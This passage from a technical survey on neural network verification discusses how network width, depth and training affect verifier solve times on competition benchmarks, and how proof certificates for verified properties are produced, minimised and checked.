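|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 0.64 | −0.04 to 1.04 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.40 to 0.60 | −0.20 to 1.25 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.36 to 0.64 | −0.20 to 1.54 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.40 to 0.60 | −0.20 to 1.84 | 8 |

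With four layers, interval arithmetic classifies every neuron as stable. With eight layers, it classifies eight neurons as unstable, so the search tree can have up to 256 leaves, even though no neuron ever changes phase.

Better methods avoid this error. CROWN, the bound propagation method at the core of α,β-CROWN, expresses each bound as a linear function of earlier values and substitutes backwards until it reaches the inputs, so weights can cancel before it computes numerical bounds. In this example it would find every neuron stable at any depth. When some neurons are unstable, CROWN also loses precision with depth, because the error from relaxing one neuron passes through all the later weights and adds to the errors from later neurons.

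Width also affects how fast the intervals grow. In an untrained network with n neurons per layer, random weights usually have a variance of 2/n, which keeps the values at about the same size from layer to layer. The absolute weights of one neuron then add up to about 1.13·√n, or 11 for n = 100 and 23 for n = 400. Quadrupling the number of neurons per layer therefore doubles the factor by which the intervals grow at each layer, and after five layers they could be 32 times wider than in the narrower network. Training can greatly increase or reduce this growth.

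### The cost of each step

Each pass through a bigger network also takes longer. Doubling the width of a fully connected network quadruples the number of weights between two hidden layers, while doubling the depth roughly doubles the total number of weights.

*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) gives an explicit bound for one verifier. It encloses the possible outputs in a zonotope, a set described by a centre and a list of direction vectors called generators. One iteration of its branch and bound takes time

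O(κq³ + ξpq²),

where κ is the number of layers, q the number of generators, p the number of output constraints and ξ the number of new subproblems per split. With everything else fixed, the bound grows linearly with depth. Width acts mainly through q, since each unstable neuron normally contributes a generator of its own, and doubling q multiplies the first term by eight.

The time per iteration grows polynomially with both width and depth. If total solve time grows exponentially with either, the exponential growth must come from the number of iterations, which increases with unstable neurons and loose bounds.

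### The same architecture at two widths

The 2026 competition included Challenging Certified Training, a benchmark proposed by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University. It contains three pairs of convolutional image classifiers. Each pair consists of a CNN-7, which is a standard seven-layer design, and a wider version of it. Ladner and colleagues report how α,β-CROWN performed on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

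In the table, standard accuracy is the share of images the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proves that no allowed change to the image alters the prediction. The "violated" column, which is not in the competition report, is standard accuracy minus certified accuracy and the share of time-outs. This assumes that every time-out was on an image the network classifies correctly.

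| Images, radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Violated | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 10.92% | 6.58% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 10.76% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 20.36% | 1.34% |
| | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 21.82% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 11.04% | 2.36% |
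| | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 9.53% | 4.01% |

On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, the wide network has more than twice as many time-outs as the narrow one. Its certified accuracy is almost six percentage points lower, but the share of images with a known counterexample is practically the same. The wide network may well be the more robust of the two, but the time-outs make it impossible to tell. Its true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the narrow network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%.

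On TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, the wide network has 1.7 times as many time-outs as the other network. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, the two networks have 134 and 132 time-outs, so width makes almost no difference.

Training is a likely reason. Kaulen trained all six networks with MTL-IBP, which combines a loss on images altered by an attack with a loss on the worst output within the bounds computed by interval arithmetic. The second loss penalises the multiplication by |W| described above. A network that has to withstand changes of 8/255 probably needs a much stronger penalty, and a strong enough penalty leaves few neurons unstable at any width. The stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues likewise left far fewer unstable neurons at 8/255 than at 2/255. The competition report doesn't include counts of unstable neurons for the six networks, so this explanation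 remains untested.

The weight of the interval penalty may also differ within a pair. In the first pair, the wide network is more accurate but harder to certify, and a weaker interval penalty would be expected to have the same effect at the same width. Kaulen trained each network separately, and a second training run could have produced a different number of time-outs. Chance in the choice of test images is much less likely to explain the two large differences, because they are based on hundreds of time-outs per network.

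The time-out rates do not show how much slower the wide networks are, because that depends on how many images have solve times just below the limit. If doubling the time limit always halves the number of unsolved images, the increase from 658 to 1,433 time-outs corresponds to a slowdown by a factor of 2.2. If doubling the limit always removes only 29% of the unsolved images, the same increase corresponds to a factor of 4.7.

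Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out at 1,000 seconds each, using almost 35 days of solver time without producing a verdict. Kaulen considers complete verification a growing bottleneck for this kind of research, because better training is of limited use if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time. The competition report's discussion of rising computational demands also cites earlier work by Kaulen, Matthias König and Holger Hoos on when to terminate a branch-and-bound run.

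The competition used only 60 of the 60,000 instances. For each network, Kaulen drew two that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. Since every network has the same mix, the competition results cannot show an effect of width. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances. If the published results list each network's instances in order of difficulty, as the solve times suggest, at least three of the 18 earlier time-outs had counterexamples, which a solver found in less than 30 seconds each. An instance can therefore time out because the first attack on the network missed a counterexample, not because the proof is long.

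### Networks with different depths

MetaRoom is one of two competition benchmarks that include networks of different depths. Its convolutional networks have four or six layers and recognise objects in a room. Solvers must verify that a tiny camera movement, for example of 0.01 millimetres, does not change the result. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright each solved 99 of the 100 instances. Since each left only one unsolved, any further effect of depth on these solvers would have to appear in their solve times. nnenum, which runs without a GPU, solved only 52. Larger networks could be an obstacle for it, but the totals do not separate the two depths.

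The other benchmark contains two residual networks that classify CIFAR-100 photographs. In a residual network, shortcuts carry values past some of the layers. The medium network has 17 convolutional layers and the large one has 19, and both end with two fully connected layers. The networks also differ in width, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Each network has 100 instances, with a time limit of 100 seconds per instance.

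Ladner and colleagues list the results by instance number and do not say which network each instance uses. The solve times change abruptly after the first hundred instances, so those hundred probably use the medium network and the rest use the large one. The table's counts of α,β-CROWN verdicts are based on that assumption.

| | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | 65 | 62 |
| Violated | 15 | 18 |
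| Undecided | 20 | 20 |
| Usual time per proof, α,β-CROWN | 19 s | 24 to 25 s |
| Usual time per proof, Bright | about 29 s | about 70 s |

α,β-CROWN decided 80 instances on each network. Most of its proofs took almost exactly the same time within each group, which one wouldn't expect if the time depended on the size of a search tree. The solver probably spent most of it on a fixed stage of computing bounds, and this stage takes longer on a larger network. The increase for Bright, by a factor of about 2.4, has the same uniform pattern.

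The two networks may differ in difficulty despite their equal shares, because the benchmark excludes images that CROWN could verify without splitting. If CROWN fails on more images with the large network, the images left for that network include some that are only slightly too hard for CROWN, which would make its 100 instances look easier.

The drop was much sharper for ACT, which decided 49 instances in the first group and none in the second. It missed even the false properties in the second group, for which other solvers found counterexamples within seconds, so it probably failed to process the larger network at all, perhaps for lack of memory or time. Depth and width can make a network unsolvable for a particular program in this way even if the search tree doesn't grow.

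Depth is also not necessary for a network to be slow to verify, as the one-layer network of Tjeng and colleagues showed.

### A series of artificial networks

The competition benchmark TLLVerifyBench covers a much larger range of sizes. Its networks are two-level lattices, which evaluate a set of linear functions, take the minimum within groups of them, and output the largest of these minima. James Ferlez, who proposed the benchmark, generated the networks at random in eight sizes, from 8 to 64 linear functions in steps of 8, with as many groups as functions. Written as ordinary ReLU networks, they have from about 17,000 to 67 million parameters, most of which are zero.

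α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved all 32 instances, so an increase in size by a factor of several thousand did not push any of them past the time limit. The networks have only two inputs, though. A solver can divide the input square into small pieces instead of splitting on neurons, and two dimensions leave few directions in which to divide.

Other solvers did less well, mainly on proofs. Twelve of the properties are false and 20 are true. NNV found counterexamples to all 12 false properties but proved only eight of the true ones, and nnenum found 11 counterexamples and proved three. The unproved properties may be those of the largest networks, but the totals combine all sizes and so can't confirm this. Random lattice networks are also a poor model for trained classifiers with thousands of inputs.

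### One architecture, three training methods

If width and depth determined the solve time, two networks with the same layers would take about equally long on the same images. The CORA benchmark, named after the verifier whose developers proposed it, provides a direct test. All its networks have seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs, or 1,750 in total. The developers trained this architecture on three collections of images (MNIST, the house numbers in SVHN, and CIFAR-10), using three methods for each:

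- standard training, which considers only the images themselves
- interval training, which penalises the worst output that interval arithmetic considers possible
- set-based training, which passes a whole set of altered images through the network as a zonotope

There are nine networks in total. Each property applies to the three networks trained on the same dataset, so they share an image and region and differ only in their weights. The time limit averages 30 seconds per instance.

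The first 60 instances consist of 20 properties, each checked on three networks in turn. The competition report does not label the networks by training method, so the table numbers them by their position in the list. The table gives the best result any solver achieved.

| Network | Holds | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Third | 20 | 0 | 0 |

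α,β-CROWN found the counterexamples on the first network in about 0.3 seconds each and proved every property on the third within two seconds. No solver could decide more than one of the 20 properties on the second network before the time limit.

The first network is probably the one with standard training, which does nothing to remove counterexamples. The second and third would then come from interval and set-based training, though the published results don't show which is which. One of these methods produced a network that is trivial to verify, and the other produced one that every solver in the competition failed on, even though the two networks have the same layers and the same number of neurons.

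SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that looks for counterexamples and then computes bounds without splitting, proved all 20 properties of the third network. Each proof therefore needed only one leaf, out of a worst case of 2^1750 for the network's 1,750 neurons.

The remaining 120 instances are less informative about training. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 108 of them, proved five and left seven undecided. When nearly all properties are false, a solver can settle most instances with a good attack alone, so the share solved is a poor measure of how hard the network would be to prove safe. The benchmark's overall solve rate of 84% is likewise a misleading measure of what complete verifiers can do with a network of this size, because only 25 of the 152 solved instances are proofs.

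### Changing the size without retraining

All the trained networks compared so far differ in their weights as well as their size. A series of fully connected networks can at least vary width and depth separately. *SART* (2026) compares verifiers on six MNIST networks. Two have five layers and differ in width, with 50 and 80 neurons per layer. Another two have 100 neurons per layer and differ in depth, with six and nine layers. The weights still differ within each pair, so separating the effect of size from chance variation in training would require several trained networks of each size.

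A network can also be enlarged without changing its function. Copying every hidden neuron and dividing its outgoing weights equally between the two copies doubles the width. U also doubles, so the worst-case bound rises from 2^U to 2^(2U). The computed intervals stay the same, because two half-weights contribute as much as one full weight. Both copies receive the same input, so they are always in the same phase. A solver that detects this can fix the phase of both with one split and needs no more leaves than before.

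Extra depth can add even less solve time. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so an added layer that copies each value and applies the ReLU again changes nothing. All its neurons are stable, and interval arithmetic does not widen the bounds across it. A hundred such layers would add time to each subproblem but no unstable neurons.

Li and Nguyen's control networks come close to this construction. They add neurons and a layer but no instability, and most solvers took about as long on them as on the originals. When a network is enlarged and retrained and becomes much slower to verify, the likely cause is that its new weights leave more neurons unstable, loosen the bounds or reduce the margin.

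## How large are the certificates, and how do they grow?

Verifiers are complicated programs, and most use floating-point arithmetic, so a bug or rounding error can make a verifier report a false property as proven. A certificate lets a simpler program check the result without trusting the verifier. Its size is also a measure of computational work that does not depend on the computer's speed.

If the property is violated, the certificate is a counterexample. For an ACAS Xu network, this is five numbers, and checking it takes one run of the network, or about 13,000 multiplications. A network with layers twice as wide needs about four times as many. If the property holds, the certificate has to show that no input in the region violates it.

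### Why some proofs are probably long

A decision problem is in NP if every "yes" instance has a certificate that is short (polynomial in the size of the instance) and quick to check. It is in coNP if every "no" instance has one. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP because the counterexample is a short certificate. It would also be in coNP if every property that holds had a short proof.

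If every property that holds for a network had a short proof, NP would equal coNP. The translation by Katz and colleagues turns a 3-SAT formula that no assignment satisfies into a network and a property that holds, and the network is only polynomially larger than the formula. A short proof of the property would therefore be a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Every problem in NP translates into 3-SAT in a similar way, so every "no" answer to a problem in NP would also have a short proof. Isac and colleagues note that whether NP equals coNP is a major open problem. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ.

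If they do differ, no certificate format can keep every proof short, including formats not yet invented. Like NP-completeness, this concerns only the worst case, so the properties of trained networks may still have short proofs.

### A vector at every leaf

At every leaf of the search tree, the certificate of Isac and colleagues must prove that the linear constraints alone contradict each other. These constraints are a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each of the network's variables, and a set of equations A·V = 0, where V lists those variables.

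Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear constraints, guarantees that a short proof exists whenever no V satisfies them all. The proof is a vector w with one number per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds the results, which gives a single equation of the form Σcᵢxᵢ = 0. Within the bounds, the left side can be at most

Σ cᵢ·u(xᵢ) over all positive cᵢ, plus Σ cᵢ·l(xᵢ) over all negative cᵢ.

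If this maximum is negative, the left side can never equal zero, so the leaf contains no counterexample.

The two-ReLU example of Isac and colleagues shows the calculation. The network has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and computes

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁, f₂ = ReLU(b₂), y = f₂.

The solver looks for an input that gives an output y between 0.25 and 0.5. Its search tree has three leaves:

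- With the first neuron inactive, b₁ can be at most 0. But x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- With the first neuron active and the second inactive, f₂ is 0. But y = f₂ has to be at least 0.25.
- With both neurons active, b₂ has to be at least 0, and the contradiction only appears after combining several equations.

In the last leaf, both ReLUs are linear, so there are five equations:

1. x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
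2. −2f₁ − b₂ = 0
3. f₂ − y = 0
4. b₁ − f₁ = 0
5. b₂ − f₂ = 0

The vector in the certificate is (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). Multiplying and adding gives

−2(x₁ − x₂ − b₁) + (−2f₁ − b₂) − 2(b₁ − f₁) = −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0.

The b₁ and f₁ terms cancel. Since x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and b₂ ≥ 0, the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it cannot be 0.

Checking the vector takes a few multiplications and additions, with no search or division. Finding it also takes little computation for a solver like Marabou, which uses the simplex algorithm. Simplex adds multiples of equations to each other, so the solver only has to record which multiples it used.

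### Lemmas and the size estimate

Solvers also use the ReLUs to tighten bounds. If f = ReLU(b) and f is at most 5, then b is also at most 5, because b never exceeds f. Combining the linear equations cannot always prove such a bound, so the certificate stores it as a lemma with the new bound, the rule that produced it, and a vector that proves the earlier bound (here f ≤ 5). A lemma is valid at its node of the tree and at every node below it.

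Lemmas can replace splits. In the example, b₁ is at least 1, so the first neuron is always active and f₁ is at least 1. Then b₂ is at most −2, so the second neuron is always inactive and f₂ is 0, which contradicts f₂ ≥ 0.25. The resulting certificate for the same property has two lemmas and a single leaf. The size of a certificate therefore depends on how the solver reached its result as well as on the network and the property.

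For a certificate with L leaves, M lemmas and m equations, the size is roughly

(L + M)·m numbers,

plus a short description of each split. The number of equations grows linearly with the number of neurons. Each neuron has one equation for its weighted sum and up to one more that links its input to its output, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs and five outputs has about 600. The tree has 2L − 1 nodes, so if the solver learns at most k lemmas per node, M is at most k(2L − 1). As long as k stays polynomial in the size of the network, only the number of leaves can make the certificate grow exponentially, and that number is at most 2^U.

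Isac and colleagues store two vectors for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. When a bound improves, the solver overwrites its vector with one that derives the new bound directly from the constraints of the current node, so the memory for these vectors doesn't grow with the number of improvements. A certificate that recorded every tightened bound would be far larger, because one run of simplex can tighten thousands of bounds, many of which play no part in the final contradiction.

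### The certificates for ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues added certificates to Marabou and tested it on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each. Marabou reported that the property holds in 113 of the 180 instances. The certificates for these 113 had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 12,900 per instance, compared with a worst case of 2^300 leaves. A complete tree with 12,900 leaves would split on fewer than 14 neurons along each path.

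The number of leaves per instance probably varies widely around the average, but Isac and colleagues give only the total. Reluplex's split counts differed widely between the ACAS Xu properties. If Marabou's trees varied as much, a minority of the instances account for most of the 1.46 million leaves.

The checker accepted every leaf of 97 certificates. It rejected 77 leaves across the other 16, usually a few per certificate, though one had many more. Isac and colleagues passed all 77 to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed each contradiction in under 20 seconds. Marabou's verdicts on these leaves were therefore right despite errors in the recorded vectors, which probably came from rounding.

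On average, producing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time, and checking them took 66.5% less time than solving.

The 5.7% may understate the overhead of certificates. Isac and colleagues switched off Marabou's bound-tightening methods that could not yet supply proofs. Looser bounds usually lead to more splits, so an unrestricted Marabou might have produced smaller trees for the same properties. The certificates also begin after Marabou has simplified the problem in preprocessing, so checking them would not reveal an error made there.

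### Removing unnecessary lemmas

Later measurements show that leaves make up only a small part of these certificates. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues counted the vectors for both leaves and lemmas. On the ACAS Xu instances that Marabou solved in every configuration they tried, the average certificate had 302,021 vectors. At about 600 eight-byte numbers per vector, storing every vector in full would take roughly 1.5 gigabytes. Marabou ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of the 180 instances.

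Marabou stores lemmas as it learns them, even though some may never be used in a proof. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues remove the unused ones by tracing dependencies backwards from each leaf. The contradiction at a leaf uses the upper bounds of variables with positive coefficients and the lower bounds of those with negative coefficients. The program keeps any lemma that supplied one of these bounds, then examines that lemma's own vector in the same way. It deletes an unused lemma once the solver has finished the part of the tree in which the lemma is valid.

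Some of the remaining lemmas are also unnecessary, because many contradictions would hold even with looser bounds. Suppose the sum at a leaf must equal 0 but can be at most −2, and one of its bounds comes from a lemma that lowered a variable's upper limit from 1 to 0. If the variable has a coefficient of 1, dropping the lemma raises the maximum from −2 to −1, which is still negative, so the proof does not need the lemma. The program removes the lemmas with the smallest effect first and stops before the contradiction disappears. Another version starts with the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, since removing one of these may make several more unnecessary.

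On ACAS Xu, tracing dependencies reduced the average certificate from 302,021 vectors to 59,231, and using up the slack reduced it further to 52,890. Average checking time fell from 66 to 8 seconds, but total solving time rose by 11%. With dependency tracing alone, Marabou no longer ran out of memory on any instance. It proved 107 properties instead of 82, and 29 instances reached the five-hour time limit.

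The method cannot remove leaves, because every leaf needs its own proof. The 52,890 remaining vectors therefore include all the leaf proofs, so at least 82% of the original vectors belonged to lemmas. Minimisation also does not change how certificates grow with the search tree, because the certificate for a tree with a million leaves still contains at least a million leaf proofs after every lemma is removed.

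### Certificates on networks of different sizes

Nobody appears to have published measurements of certificate size on a series of networks that differ only in width or depth. The closest substitute is Isac, Refaeli and colleagues' comparison of six benchmarks, whose networks have 32 to 1,750 hidden neurons. The table gives averages over the instances that Marabou solved in every configuration. The last column, checking time divided by the number of vectors, is not in the paper.

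| Benchmark | Hidden neurons | Vectors | Vectors after minimisation | Checking time | Time per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.01 ms |
| MaxLeaky, wine types | 112 | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.67 s | 0.05 ms |
| SafeNLP, sentences | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.89 s | 0.11 ms |
| Cersyve, control systems | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.77 s | 0.08 ms |
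| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.37 s | 0.22 ms |
| CORA, MNIST digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 33 ms |

(The times are those before minimisation.)

Up to ACAS Xu, larger networks tend to have more vectors. The CORA network is an exception, with almost six times as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network but only a sixth as many vectors. This doesn't show that large networks have small certificates, because each CORA certificate covers only a ninth of the original question. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues divided each CORA instance into nine, one for each wrong digit. The average also excludes 81 of the 189 resulting instances, on which Marabou reached its five-hour limit.

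Certificate sizes can be censored in the same way as solve times. An instance that runs out of time or memory leaves no complete certificate, and these instances would have had the largest certificates. Each step takes longer on a big network, so the solver can build only a small tree before the time limit. The memory limit also censors certificates on small networks. SafeNLP's networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, yet Marabou exceeded its two-gigabyte memory limit on 272 of the 1,080 instances, and still did on 208 with minimisation.

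The time per vector is easier to interpret, because it does not depend on how many vectors the solver produced. To check a vector, the program multiplies it by the matrix A, which contains the network's weights. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights and the CORA network about 573,000, or 44 times as many, but checking one vector took about 150 times as long for the CORA network. The time may have grown more than the number of weights because the larger network's vectors have fewer zeros and its matrix no longer fits in the processor's cache. So the time per vector could plausibly increase a hundredfold without any exponential growth. We cannot tell from these data how fast the number of vectors grows.

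The effect of minimisation also varies. It removed 82% of the vectors for ACAS Xu, CORA and SafeNLP, but only 37% for MaxLeaky, whose network contains other activation functions besides ReLU. Solving took between 2% less and 24% more time than before, with the largest increase on CORA.

### Checkers that can themselves be trusted

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the benefit of certificates as having to verify the checker instead of the verifier. Proving that a verifier has no errors is usually infeasible, but a checker is small enough that one might prove it correct. Marabou's own checker is an ordinary C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can also contain bugs and make rounding errors.

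In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Their version uses exact arithmetic, and they began to prove that it accepts only valid certificates. They compared it with the C++ checker on five ACAS Xu certificates. "Without lemmas" means the checker accepts the lemmas without checking them. The times are for the version that stores vectors as ordinary lists.

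| Network, property | C++ | Exact, without lemmas | Exact, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 9), property 3 | 5.1 s | 167 s | 878 s |
| (2, 9), property 4 | 5.7 s | 207 s | 1,020 s |
| (3, 7), property 3 | 10.6 s | 300 s | 1,494 s |
| (5, 7), property 3 | 2.6 s | 58 s | 311 s |
| (5, 9), property 3 | 15.1 s | 425 s | 2,210 s |

Even among these five, the longest check takes six to seven times as long as the shortest. The complete exact check is about 150 times slower than the C++ program. Checking lemmas takes about 80% of its time on every certificate, which fits the finding that at least 82% of the vectors in the later ACAS Xu certificates belonged to lemmas. Skipping these checks saves a lot of time, but the result is no longer guaranteed, because an incorrect lemma could make a false contradiction look valid. With a different way of storing vectors, the exact checker took 11 to 50 seconds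 when it skipped the lemma checks and 27 minutes to more than three hours when it included them.

At 150 times the C++ time, an exact check of the average ACAS Xu certificate in the minimisation experiment would take almost three hours before minimisation and about 20 minutes after. For the CORA network, the times would be almost three days before and 11 hours after. These are rough figures because the experiments used different computers and versions of Marabou, but they show that certificate size can decide whether an exact check is practical. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) continued the work on a checker with a proof of its own correctness.

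### Storing less, or proving something smaller

Marabou's certificates rely on simplex, but the fastest solvers mostly use bound propagation on GPUs to bound their subproblems. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues expect certificates to be harder to produce for such methods, because the certificate would also have to prove that each relaxation contains the activation function it replaces.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025) uses a different format, meant for many solvers. Each certificate records a tree of activation patterns, which are the phases the solver assigned to the neurons. The paper includes a checking algorithm with a proof of correctness and reports that existing verifiers can produce these certificates efficiently. On a benchmark of 16 networks, the largest with several thousand neurons, the checker significantly outperformed earlier ones.

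A certificate that recorded only the splits would take far less space than one with Farkas vectors. The average ACAS Xu tree has 12,900 leaves and therefore 12,899 splits. Naming the neuron at each split takes about two bytes, so the full record would take less than 30 kilobytes. The Farkas vectors for the same leaves, at about 600 eight-byte numbers each, would take about 60 megabytes. Without the vectors, however, a checker has to find the contradiction at every leaf itself, for example by solving a linear program. Both kinds of certificate still grow in proportion to the number of leaves.

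Proving the property on a smaller network could reduce that number. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) divide the certificate into two independent parts. One proves that the property holds for a simplified network. The other proves that the simplified network covers every output of the original, so the property must hold there too.

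The simplification removes neurons with similar output ranges and adds their possible contribution to the next layer as an interval. In one example with five hidden neurons, two output exactly 0 and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. Their weights into the output neuron are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The simplified network drops all three and adds an unknown number from that range to the output. If the solver then finds a counterexample that fails on the original network, the method restores some detail and tries again.

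The proof that the simplification is valid has one step per layer, and each step only compares weights and intervals, so this part grows polynomially with the network. The other part has fewer neurons to split on and shorter vectors, but the added intervals widen the range of possible outputs and reduce the margin, which could lead to more splits among the remaining neurons. Elboher and colleagues expect considerably smaller certificates overall, but they call their work preliminary and have not yet measured certificate size or checking time.

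Certificates can also help the solver avoid leaves. Suppose the solver has split on ten neurons to reach a leaf, but the contradiction there relies on the phases of only three of them. Then no counterexample has those three phases, whichever of the 128 possible combinations of phases the other seven neurons have. The solver can record this as a clause (at least one of the three phases must be different) and skip every later subproblem that violates it.

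*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) formalises this with a "guarded" certificate, which pairs a Farkas vector with the phases it relies on, and proves that the resulting clause is valid. *PICID* (2025) also learns clauses from the proofs a solver produces during its search. A clause can rule out more of the remaining search when its contradiction depends on fewer phases.

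## Why do verifiers examine so few of the possible cases?

Zhou and colleagues give a worst case for any activation function made of linear pieces. A verifier that distinguishes the pieces may have to examine K^U combinations, where U is the number of unstable neurons and K is the maximum number of pieces per neuron. For ReLU, K is 2, so each neuron that becomes stable halves the bound.

Actual search trees have far fewer leaves than there are combinations of ReLU phases. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs, which allow 2^300 combinations, but their certificates had only about 12,900 leaves on average. Most combinations don't occur for any input, and a verifier can often decide a huge number of the others at once.

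### Most combinations never occur

In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden neuron's input is zero along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. The neuron is active on one side of the line and inactive on the other. With three neurons, the lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight combinations of active and inactive neurons is impossible.

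More generally, the Nth line crosses each earlier line at most once. The crossings cut it into at most N pieces, and each piece divides one region in two. N lines therefore create at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. With n inputs the lines become hyperplanes, and the same argument gives at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of N. For N = 300 and n = 5, this is about 2.0 × 10^10, compared with 2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90 combinations of phases. For a fixed number of inputs, the bound grows polynomially with width, roughly as N^n/n!.

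Depth has a stronger effect than width. Within one region the earlier layers are linear, so the neurons of the next layer again act like hyperplanes and can divide the region further. The overall bound is therefore the product of the bounds for each layer. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, so the bound is about 2.4 million regions per layer and 1.8 × 10^38 overall. Doubling the width would multiply the overall bound by about 10^9, while doubling the depth would square it.

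A verifier can keep its tree within the bound by splitting neurons layer by layer, and only when both phases are possible. In this order, the next neuron's input is always a linear function of the network's inputs, so two linear programs can check this. Every leaf then contains at least one region, so there can't be more leaves than regions.

This argument doesn't help explain why verifiers examine so few cases for image networks. If no layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, the bound is exactly 2^N for N neurons in total. The CORA networks for MNIST have 784 inputs and 250 neurons per layer, so the bound excludes none of their 2^1750 combinations.

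*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence on how the number of regions grows in trained networks. A barrier certificate is a function used to prove that a physical system starting in a safe state never reaches an unsafe one. The proof must show that the system can't leave the safe side of the boundary where the function equals zero. When the function is a ReLU network, the method finds one region on this boundary, moves through neighbouring regions until it has found every region on the boundary, and checks the condition in each.

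The table shows what happened when the number of neurons in a single hidden layer tripled. The last three columns give the factor by which each quantity grew, calculated from the published run times and the formulas above.

| Inputs | Neurons | Run time | Bound on regions | 2^N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 → 96 | 24 | 9 | 2 × 10^19 |
| 3 | 32 → 96 | 89 | 27 | 2 × 10^19 |
| 4 | 16 → 48 | 1,040 | 85 | 4 × 10^9 |

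The run time grew faster than the bound on regions but much more slowly than 2^N. Some extra growth is expected, because a region has up to one constraint per neuron, so it takes longer to process in a larger network. The evidence is limited because each row covers a different physical system, there is only one network of each size, and run time is only a proxy for the number of regions.

Arranging the neurons in two layers made little difference in the smaller cases. With two inputs, two layers of 32 neurons took 30% less time than one layer of 64. With three inputs, they took 14% less.

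### One bound can settle many combinations

A leaf that the solver reaches after d splits covers 2^(U−d) combinations of phases, including any that are impossible. If the relaxation proves the property at that leaf, the solver doesn't have to check those combinations separately.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* includes a small example with two inputs and four hidden neurons, all unstable at first. The solver has to show that output y₀ always exceeds output y₁. A positive value of p, the lower bound on y₀ minus the upper bound on y₁, proves the property.

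p starts at −0.166. The solver tightens the neurons' bounds with linear programs, which raises p to −0.094 and shows that one neuron is always active, leaving eight of the original 16 combinations. The solver then splits on another neuron. When that neuron is inactive, p is 0.0001, which is just enough for a proof that covers four of the eight combinations without further splitting. When it is active, p is still −0.094, and the solver has to keep splitting.

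Trees for much larger networks can also be shallow. On a competition benchmark of CIFAR-100 classifiers, the best configuration that Zhou and colleagues tested needed an average of 122 subproblems per proved property. A binary tree of that size has about 61 leaves and, if balanced, is six splits deep. However, this average covers only the 131 properties the solver proved within the time limit. Up to 37 others may also hold, and their trees could be much larger.

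### One split can stabilise other neurons

Most neurons are often stable before the search begins. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, find these neurons with CROWN, then delete the inactive ones and merge the active ones into a smaller number. The reduced network computes the same outputs on the whole input region and has fewer ReLUs, by a factor of 10.6 on average and 95 in the best case.

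α,β-CROWN ran only 1.5 times faster on the reduced networks. The solver doesn't need to split on stable neurons anyway, so removing them mainly makes each subproblem cheaper.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard. A fast method will therefore miss some stable neurons at the start, but the solver can find more as its splits tighten the bounds.

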